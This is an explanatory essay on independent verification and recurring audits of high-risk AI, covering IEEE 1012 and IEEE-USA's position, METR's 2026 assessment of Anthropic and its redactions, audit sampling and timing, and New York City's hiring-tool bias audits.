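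One fault may reflect a shared blind spot. In a service for lending equipment, the builder's tests and the second Claude found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run and missed the other one every time. GPT-5.5 must have missed it every time too, since it did no better on any fault. That fault looks more like a hard case in Eckhardt and Lee's sense than a weakness of one model, but a single fault is weak evidence.

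### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent case shows how an assessor can have some of the three kinds of independence without the others. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was estimating a rate of progress rather than checking a product against requirements, so the assessment was not verification under IEEE 1012, but readers had the same reasons to ask how independent it was.

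Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

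METR did fairly well on the technical test, since it used its own staff and did its own analysis. Its main measure was a shared tool, Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities, but METR checked how much its estimate depended on how it used the index. Other reasonable analytical choices gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also did much of its data analysis with free tokens (units of metered model use) from Anthropic, so it was presumably using the company's own product to study the company.

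In mid-October, while the assessment was still under way, METR's working conditions moved closer to IEEE's integrated form. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. This gives them a much better view of the systems, but also more opportunity to absorb the company's assumptions.

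The failure was clearer on the managerial test, which under IEEE 1012 requires that the checkers decide what to examine. METR is a separate organisation, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, which is more than the standard requires. But it depended on the company for access, and acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. A company that can withdraw access has much the same hold over an evaluator as one that controls its budget. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

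METR's published judgements do not suggest that it was simply trying to please Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But an outsider can't tell whether METR would have written more sharply if it had not needed Anthropic to give it access again.

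### Reporting to managers and reporting to the public

IEEE's rule on free reporting lets checkers report their findings to programme management, but gives them no right to tell anyone else. A checker who is fully independent in IEEE's sense could deliver a damning report to the benefits agency, and the applicants might never hear of it. IEEE-USA's recommendation on publication goes further, but it covers only government bodies and their own systems.

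Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions kept nothing from Anthropic's managers, who already had the evidence that METR studied.

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed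 none of its conclusions. A company's right can influence what an evaluator writes even if the company never uses it, so the right to disclose redactions is an improvement.

Readers still have to trust METR on much of its case. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

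How much this matters depends on how settled the checker's methods are. If lawyers and engineers agree on how to calculate an applicant's income, a trustworthy checker's verdict may be enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence before they can develop standards. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument seems right for questions as new as the one METR studied. METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

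A legislature could examine the evidence in confidence, without it being published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report, and suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

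## Why does IEEE-USA want this for high-risk AI?

IEEE-USA first made the recommendation on 21 July 2020, in the position statement *Artificial Intelligence: Accelerating Inclusive Innovation by Building Trust*. IEEE-USA writes such statements for Congress, federal agencies, judges and state governments. In the two central sentences, quoted by Matthews and colleagues, IEEE-USA writes that high-risk AI systems "ought to be independently verified and validated" under IEEE 1012 before deployment, and should "be subject to recurring post-deployment audit, including with respect to their operators". It adds that government bodies should publish the verification and audit reports for their own high-risk systems.

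### What the recommendation would require

At the benefits agency, an outside party would check the program before it advised on a real applicant. After that, auditors would periodically examine both the program and the caseworkers, and the agency would publish the reports from the initial check and the audits. A bank that used a similar program to assess borrowers would need the same checks and audits but could keep the reports private.

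The two sentences leave open how often auditors should return, who should pay them, and whether an agency may go ahead after a bad report. IEEE 1012 has no pass mark, so on a literal reading an agency could publish a damning report and still launch the program, with only embarrassment to deter it.

In the same statement, IEEE-USA said that governments should not buy AI systems "shielded from independent validation and verification, and public review". An agency can follow this rule without a new law by refusing to sign a contract. Suppliers often shield a program by claiming that it is a trade secret, but IEEE-USA said that intellectual property should not prevent "duly limited disclosure" of the information people need to judge whether a system is effective, fair and safe. In lawsuits, courts could order disclosure under protective orders, which restrict who sees the material. A supplier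 would therefore have to show its source code to the checkers but not to the public.

Matthews and colleagues explain that checkers typically need the code because some faults appear only with particular inputs, which a tester who can't see the code may never try. Suppose the benefits program mishandles applicants whose employer changed its name during the year, and they make up one in 10,000. A test on a thousand randomly chosen applicants would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but someone reading the code might notice the faulty line. Reading the code helps less with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, because no single line contains the rule.

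### The position from 2021 to 2026

IEEE-USA has addressed this subject many times, usually in different words. Its board adopted two related statements in November 2021. One of them, *Privacy, Equity, and Justice in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), covers AI used in employment, credit, criminal justice, health systems and the allocation of public resources. In these fields, IEEE-USA wanted the law to "require mechanisms for (and permit)" independent verification and validation. This is weaker than the 2020 wording, since a supplier who made a program available for independent checking would comply even if no one ever checked it. The statement contains nothing about IEEE 1012, recurring audits or public reports. But it selects systems by field, so the rule would apply without anyone first having to settle a system's integrity level.

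The other statement, IEEE-USA's *Democratic Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites the 2020 recommendation in a footnote. Its own text is vaguer and calls for accountability mechanisms "where possible" for groups whose AI systems could violate human rights.

IEEE 1012 came up again in April 2022, when NIST invited comments on a draft guide to managing AI risks. NIST had mentioned "implementation tiers" in an earlier concept paper but left them out of the draft. In its *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), IEEE-USA asked NIST to put them back. The most demanding tier would cover systems that affect life, well-being and liberty, and another would cover systems that affect substantial opportunities. IEEE-USA recommended including IEEE 1012 because the standard's integrity levels identify where the public needs independent checks. In longer comments attached to the response,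 the IEEE Standards Association repeatedly cited an IEEE standard on ethics in system design but did not mention IEEE 1012.

Matthews and colleagues gave the fullest defence of the recommendation in September 2022. They also strengthened its wording, writing that high-risk systems "must" undergo independent checks instead of the 2020 statement's "ought to". They tied high risk to IEEE 1012's grades of consequence and likelihood.

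In July 2023, Palacio, then president of IEEE-USA, suggested to the White House science office that independent auditors could examine federally purchased AI every year "under confidentiality agreements" (Palacio, 2023). This is more specific about timing than the 2020 statement, but the confidentiality may conflict with the call for public reports. Auditors could protect trade secrets while agencies published the findings, although Palacio did not propose this. Palacio also wanted contracts to require advance approval of every new version of a system.

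In August 2023, IEEE-USA published Matthews's 22-page booklet, *How Should We Regulate AI*, which draws on IEEE 1012 for ways to regulate AI and manage its risks. Three months later, IEEE-USA's board adopted the statement on AI governance. Its main text calls for organisations to conduct "AI audit assessments" to understand and document how automated decision systems affect people inside and outside the organisation, which an organisation could presumably do itself. The main text doesn't mention IEEE 1012 or independent verification. The statement cites the booklet only in a footnote to a sentence saying that potentially harmful AI systems "must be properly vetted". Two other footnotes cite the 2020 statement.

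IEEE-USA's later documents mention independent verification even less. In an April 2024 letter to the US Agency for International Development, IEEE-USA recommended a "risk-based approach" and linked it to an IEEE guide on human well-being. IEEE-USA's *Public Policy Log* (2024) records a May 2024 letter supporting a draft Senate bill on how federal agencies evaluate and buy AI. IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2025) lists ten aims for AI, data and privacy, including "appropriate accountability mechanisms" for AI in government, but not independent verification or audit. In June 2026, IEEE-USA (2026) urged a House committee to pass two bills, one giving researchers and students more access to computing power and data, and the other on training people to build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI.

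The 2020 recommendation appears to stand, since none of these documents withdraws it and the 2023 statement still cites it. But none of the documents since 2023 repeats it. According to IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees*, positions adopted by the board guide the AI policy committee's lobbying. One of those positions is a call for independent checks under IEEE 1012, though a legislator who had read only the recent letters would not know this.

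### The argument in five premises

Matthews and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI systems influence decisions about people's liberty, livelihood and health.
2. The people affected cannot test the systems themselves.
3. Developers have a conflict of interest when they vouch for their own products.
4. Engineers already have a tested procedure for independent checks, IEEE 1012.
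5. Lawmakers can contain the cost by requiring the procedure only where the risk is highest.

If all five premises are true, it seems reasonable to require independent checks under IEEE 1012 for high-risk AI, but some of the premises are stronger than others.

Few people would dispute the first premise, that the stakes are high. Matthews and colleagues mention hiring, housing, credit and criminal justice, and IEEE-USA's 2021 statement adds health. But high stakes alone don't explain why a program needs an outside checker when a caseworker making the same decisions does not. Matthews and colleagues accept that AI could make decisions more uniform and less biased. If it does, applicants will keep getting less uniform and more biased decisions while the program is being verified.

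The better reason is that a program repeats a mistake for every similar applicant, and may carry the bias of past decisions into software that outsiders can't read. Until someone tests the program, nobody knows whether it makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. The agency could include that comparison in its acceptance criteria so that the checkers test for it.

An applicant refused by an AI system sees only their own result and can't test the system on other people's cases. Matthews and colleagues therefore want to shift the burden of showing that a system is reliable from the people it affects to those who create and operate it. In a related comment to NIST in 2022, IEEE-USA asked for people subject to AI decisions to be shown separately in NIST's diagram of stakeholders, which had grouped them with the general public in the outermost circle.

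A farm worker who knows the statute can appeal, and a dozen similar appeals might expose the income rule. In its 2021 statement on privacy and equity, IEEE-USA wanted people to be able to correct the data about them and human teams to investigate errors promptly. But appeals reveal only the errors that someone notices and contests, and the clerk whom the program wrongly approved has no reason to appeal.

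The second premise shows that somebody should test the system on the applicants' behalf, but that could be a regulator or a university instead of a hired verifier. IEEE-USA raised another possibility in 2023, when it asked the government to clarify whether people may lawfully reverse-engineer and evaluate proprietary AI systems.

**Conflict of interest.** The Gujarat experiment on factory auditors supports the third premise. Auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid slanted their reports in the factories' favor, and a developer judging its own product is unlikely to do better. Developers have some reasons to be honest, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, but these are most effective when failures are obvious. A buyer notices a program that crashes every morning much sooner than one that wrongly refuses farm workers.

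Lawmakers could combine independent verification with another remedy, professional licensure. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants the standards of professional engineering licensure to apply to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety. An engineer who could lose a licence might resist pressure to approve a bad system. Licensure would reduce the conflict of interest inside the company but would not supply a second team with a fresh understanding of the problem.

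IEEE 1012 already has a track record. Matthews and colleagues call it "universally applicable and broadly accepted", and its use on nuclear weapons and spacecraft shows that demanding buyers find it workable. But this use doesn't show how many faults the standard finds, and it is little evidence of how well it would work on benefits programs.

Spacecraft engineers also start with more agreement about what the system should do. Matthews and colleagues divide questions of trust into three tiers:

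- the purpose and values a system should serve;
- the conditions it must meet before people can trust it;
- the evidence that it meets those conditions.

They place IEEE 1012 in the third tier. Before checkers can gather evidence on the benefits program, somebody has to decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable for each wrongful payment avoided. Matthews and colleagues ask which definition of fairness a system should satisfy, and IEEE 1012 cannot be used to answer that question. Checkers can object that a requirement is vague, but the agency or the legislature must make these choices.

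There may also be too few people qualified to do the work. BSA, a trade association of software companies, objected that no professional bodies govern AI auditors and that organisations can choose auditors based on whatever criteria, methods and scope they prefer. BSA wanted federal law to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. Its members would presumably be among the companies facing audits, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair because publishing a procedure does not make people competent to carry it out.

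**Cost.** The fifth premise depends on a clear boundary around the highest risks. In the benefits example, the same fault could be rated at any of the four levels. IEEE-USA has also changed where it draws the boundary. Its 2021 list of fields would include a small firm's program for sorting job applications. Its 2022 threshold depends instead on consequence and likelihood. In 2023 it called for proper vetting of any AI system likely to cause individual or societal harm, "regardless of its use context", which excludes very little.

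General-purpose models make the boundary even harder to draw. The same model might suggest recipes to one customer and advise a hospital on which patients to see first. IEEE-USA recognised in 2022 that such systems receive unpredictable inputs, and asked NIST for guidance on evaluating them separately. Under IEEE 1012, the level depends on how the model is actually used, so the hospital's system could be high-risk even if the recipe service is not. This limits the number of full checks, but each high-risk use would need its own.

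Matthews and colleagues give no estimate of the cost. They would apply the requirement to organisations of any size, which is hard on newcomers. If a check cost $300,000, a supplier with a hundred customers could recover it by charging each $3,000, but a new company with one customer would have to charge that customer the full amount. Palacio wanted policy to support start-ups and warned that owners of large models may propose regulations that favour themselves over new entrants. An expensive check could favour large companies even if none of them had lobbied for it. Public funding for checks on small suppliers would help, although it would move the cost to taxpayers.

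The first three premises make a good case for some kind of outside examination. The choice of IEEE 1012 rests on the last two, which are less certain. The five premises together don't establish the need for recurring audits, because a thorough check before launch might be enough if nothing changed afterwards. To justify recurring audits, IEEE-USA also needs to show that systems, their users or their surroundings change in ways the first check could not cover.

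### Can a check make things worse?

Matthews and colleagues argue that verification and validation cannot introduce errors, because only design and implementation create them. They say the worst a checker can do is miss an error that is already there. This is nearly true by definition if "error" means a fault in the program, because independent checkers don't write or repair the program.

Even in this narrow sense, a checker can cause an error indirectly. If a faulty test fails a sound program, the developer may introduce an error by changing code that was right. Such tests were common in Sion and April's experiment. The applicants would be no better off if the new error were attributed to the developer rather than the checker.

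The larger danger is a clean report on a faulty system. Let e be the share of applications the program wrongly recommends refusing, and c the share of those mistakes that caseworkers catch. The share of applicants who are wrongly refused is then

e(1 − c)

Suppose the agency handles 50,000 applications a year, the program is wrong on 2% of them in this way, and caseworkers who read the files carefully catch half of the mistakes. The agency wrongly refuses 500 people. Now suppose an independent verifier misses the fault and issues a favourable report, and the caseworkers relax and catch only one mistake in ten. The agency then wrongly refuses 900 people, 400 more than before, even though the program has not changed.

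Verification can still be worthwhile if it leads the developer to fix enough faults. With these figures, the developer would have to prevent more than 44% of the program's wrongful refusals to make up for the caseworkers' lost vigilance. The figures are invented, and real caseworkers might relax less, or might hardly read the files even without a report. But the example shows that the worst outcome is more than a missed error, because people act on the report. Matthews and colleagues want them to, since the evidence is meant to justify trust.

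IEEE-USA seems to have recognized this problem by November 2023. Its governance statement asks for ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause current testing and certification methods to "misinform decision makers or the public" about the risks. Publishing the reports is a partial safeguard, because outsiders can then look for gaps in the tests. For example, a benefits lawyer who noticed that every fictional applicant in the tests had steady earnings could object before caseworkers relied on the result. But the lawyer might never see the test data under the confidentiality agreements that Palacio suggested.

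### What ACM and NTIA recommend

Two other American bodies have made similar recommendations. In October 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, issued its *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, which called for compulsory independent verification and validation of systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, but did not specify IEEE 1012. ACM also wanted organisations to record their data, models and decisions so that auditors could examine them when someone suspected or alleged harm. IEEE-USA's recurring audits would not depend on a complaint. ACM's approach would probably require fewer audits, but auditors might not discover the refused farm workers if none of them complained. Matthews also helped write the ACM statement, so the two societies' agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it appears.

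The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* in March 2024. NTIA called independent audits and evaluations "central to any accountability structure" and recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI as needed. It was more tentative about timing. It asked the government to consider whether developers of certain high-risk systems should have to substantiate their claims before release, and again periodically once the systems were in use.

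A supplier could back up a narrow claim, such as that its program follows the written income rule, without showing that the rule is right. To guard against this, NTIA recommended that audits also apply substantive criteria, developed through broad consultation, whatever the developer has claimed.

NTIA's proposals give the government a larger role than IEEE-USA's do. They include national registries of high-risk AI deployments and disclosable audits, and a database of incidents. NTIA also insisted that private audits do not make regulatory inspection less important. It wanted auditors to disclose their methods and criteria for independence so that others could evaluate the auditors. IEEE-USA had sent NTIA its views in June 2023, but NTIA's recommendations do not mention IEEE 1012.

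NTIA partly agreed with BSA about the supply of auditors. It accepted that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible because the field was still immature, and that some requirements might have to start later. But it expected audit requirements to help the field mature by giving firms a reason to train auditors and develop methods. IEEE-USA's 2020 wording does not allow for a delayed start.

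## What does a recurring audit add once a system is in use?

A recurring audit can find problems that arise after the launch, and harms that appear only once many people have used the system.

### What a check before release cannot see

Suppose the supplier corrected the income rule before the launch, so the benefits program now averages earnings over twelve months. Even if its code never changes, the program can still get worse through drift, a change over time in the data it receives or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. Two years later, many applicants might deliver meals for app companies that report pay before fuel costs, which the law deducts. The program would overstate their income and recommend refusing people who qualify. Or the legislature might exempt overtime pay, so that an application that was rightly refused in December should be approved in January.

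Suppliers also update their software, and checkers can examine a change only if someone tells them about it. A supplier that runs the program on its own servers can change it without the agency noticing. The agency might also start using the program for purposes nobody validated, such as treating a recommended refusal as a reason to investigate the applicant for fraud.

A recurring audit can detect changes in how caseworkers use the program. Before the launch, checkers can watch caseworkers use it for a week, while it is new and they are cautious. After seeing a thousand sensible recommendations, a caseworker may have stopped opening the files.

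Some effects appear only when many people encounter the same system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Because these algorithms always give the same output for the same input, the researchers could work out how each applicant would have fared at every position. They found that applicants would need to apply widely to be sure that a human considered them. An employer could not have discovered this by testing the tool before using it, because it would have seen only its own applicants.

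### How an auditor would examine the benefits program

The auditor and whoever commissions the audit first agree on its scope and criteria. They must decide whether to examine the program alone or the caseworkers' decisions as well. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules on auditing hiring tools leave this choice open. The criteria might include the largest tolerable share of wrongful refusals. The agency should commit to that figure before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to adjust it to fit them.

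Next, the auditor obtains the records. For each application, these should show the version of the program, the data it received, its advice, the caseworker's decision and the result of any appeal. If the agency has kept only the final decisions, the auditor can't tell whether a mistake was the program's or the caseworker's. The agency therefore needs to keep these records from the first day.

The auditor then draws a random sample of applications to estimate the overall error rate, and usually an extra sample from groups that seem likely to be harmed, such as seasonal workers. The sample should include approvals, since a sample of refusals would miss wrongful approvals like the clerk's.

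To find out which decisions were correct, two benefits lawyers could decide each case from the statute without seeing the program's advice or the caseworker's decision, and a third could settle their disagreements. If the lawyers disagree on 5% of cases, the auditor can't rely much on a measured error rate of 2%.

The auditor also examines the caseworkers' training and conduct. The logs may show how long caseworkers spend on a file and how often they overrule the program. A more direct test is to slip in fictional applications with advice the auditor knows is wrong, and count how many of the errors the caseworkers catch.

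After that, the auditor reports the findings and the agency fixes the problems, which should include reopening the cases of people it wrongly refused. Someone needs the authority to require these fixes and check them later. New York's State Comptroller found in August 2026 that the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

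Lastly, the auditor decides whether anything needs to be verified again. If the supplier has to change the code, or has already changed it without telling anyone, independent checkers should repeat the affected tasks under IEEE 1012. If the caseworkers only need retraining, the code can stay as it is, but someone should review the operating procedures again.

### How many cases does the auditor need?

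Suppose the agency wrongly refused 2% of applicants in its first year with the program, and the auditor wants to be fairly sure of noticing if the share has since doubled to 4%. The auditor takes a random sample from each of the two years. The number of cases needed in each sample is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.02 and 0.04. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the rate has not changed. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. The result is

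n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² = 7.84 × 145 ≈ 1,140

The auditor therefore needs about 2,280 cases in all. If two lawyers each spend half an hour on every case, the review takes 2,280 hours, more than a year's work for one person. An auditor who kept the results of an earlier audit would need only half that time.

An agency that handles 600 applications a year has too few cases for an audit to reliably detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4%. The auditor could have lawyers decide every case afresh and count the wrongful refusals, but would still have only about a 53% chance of showing that the rise was more than bad luck. Several small agencies with the same program could pool their cases, although a problem in one county might then disappear in the average. They could also run thousands of fictional applicants through the program, which costs little but doesn't test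 the caseworkers.

The same formula gives very different numbers for other changes.

| Rise the auditor wants to detect | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| All applicants, from 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| All applicants, from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| All applicants, from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Seasonal workers only, from 20% to 40% | 80 |

The last row shows why it helps to sample the affected group directly. Suppose seasonal workers file 5% of applications, and wrongful refusals among them rise from 20% to 40% while nothing changes for anyone else. The overall rate then rises by only one percentage point, say from 2% to 3%. A purely random sample would need about 3,800 cases from each year to detect that rise, but 80 seasonal workers from each year would be enough. The auditor has to suspect a problem with seasonal workers first, and the hazard analysis from the original verification can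 help identify such groups.

Sampling works poorly for rare harms. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, an auditor would have to examine about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Appeals, complaints and incident reports are probably more useful than a sample for harms this rare.

### Fixed dates or triggers?

An agency could order an audit every year, or only after an event such as an update, a change in the law, a serious incident or a jump in successful appeals.

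An audit on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it suits slow drift, but it may find a fault late. If the agency handles 50,000 applications a year, a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4% of applications adds 1,000 a year. A fault that is equally likely to begin on any day will have run for six months on average when a yearly audit starts, and will have caused about 500 extra refusals. With quarterly audits the average falls to about 125 extra refusals, but the agency pays for four audits a year, and each needs as large a sample as the yearly one.

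A triggered audit can start at once, but only if somebody recognises the event and reports it. A supplier who wants to avoid an audit can describe a large update as minor, and the refused farm workers may never complain. It seems sensible to hold a full audit every year or two and a smaller one after any update that affects who gets benefits. The agency's own monitoring can supply some of the triggers, provided someone other than the supplier sets the thresholds.

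### The Carnegie Mellon process

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University set out a fuller procedure for outside examiners. They call it assurance instead of audit because they associate audits with judging a system's results after deployment. Their assurance also covers how an organisation designed, built and introduced the system, and ideally takes place after each stage of that work.

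The process has four steps:

1. The examiner identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the communities affected.
2. The examiner interviews them about each stage from the original purpose to monitoring, and collects the data, code, models and documents.
3. The examiner grades each aspect of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with one grade for the process and another for its outcome.
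4. The examiner gives the whole system one of four final grades and writes a report with recommendations. A later examiner can check whether the organisation followed them.

The lowest final grade means the examiner had too little access to judge the system. Without this grade, an examiner might issue a reassuring report based on whatever the company chose to show. The other grades are for systems that fall short of basic expectations, meet them, or meet the best current practice.

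Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also presented the process to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three different teams had worked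 on that system over time, so some knowledge about earlier decisions was lost.

The experts mostly thought the process was complete and easy to learn. But one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance, and another found the process less suitable for general-purpose AI.

This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They also interviewed nobody from the affected communities. PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance work, sponsored part of the research.

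Neither system was in regular use at the time, because the firm had abandoned one and the agency was still testing the other. The trial therefore provides little evidence about audits after deployment. Kim and colleagues suggest that if money is short, assurance may be most valuable when an organisation is deciding whether to build the system. That is a fair argument against spending the whole budget on later audits, but an early review can't detect drift.

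### New York's yearly bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains the rule.

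The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

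In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

Many employers without a report may not be breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers who answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

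Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

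**What the audits contained.** A larger collection looked worse. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to November 2024, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Even the better ratios were often unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

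s/(a + x)  to  (s + x)/(a + x)

In the earlier example, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. On this kind of assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues call extreme, 70% of the ratios they could examine might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

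Employers may also pool data with other employers who use the same tool, so a report may contain little or nothing about the employer that posts it. About a sixth of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor had generated the scores at random, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

The requirement to repeat the audit every year also worked poorly. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new report at the same web address, overwriting the earlier one. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the applicants were different or because the vendor had changed the tool.

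The State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

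The department relied mainly on complaints to decide whom to investigate, but the complaints often did not reach it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, operators misrouted 75% of their calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence of how many employers were complying.

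The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

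Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and analysis. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Do narrow audits give cover without scrutiny?

Critics worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a shallow audit to make a system look trustworthy. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which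 that auditor failed a tool.

An accurate audit can also mislead. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white candidates apply for warehouse jobs, and a tool advances 60 of the Black candidates and 40 of the white ones. Another 100 from each group apply for finance jobs, and the tool advances 20 Black candidates and 40 white ones. Overall, it advances 80 of 200 candidates from each group, so the impact ratio is 1. But for the finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black candidates is 0.5.

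Bana, one of the researchers who studied the 4 million applications, describes roughly this pattern in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found that 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on the applicant's own group. An employer who had seen only the average might have stopped checking, much as caseworkers might become less careful after a favourable verification report.

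Some auditors respond by widening the audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) adds criteria for governance and risk assessment to the statistics that the New York law requires. Lam and colleagues, who carry out audits under that law, argue that a purely mathematical view of bias misses much of the harm. They are probably right, but voluntary criteria won't be enough, because a company that wants only a certificate can hire an auditor who does the minimum.

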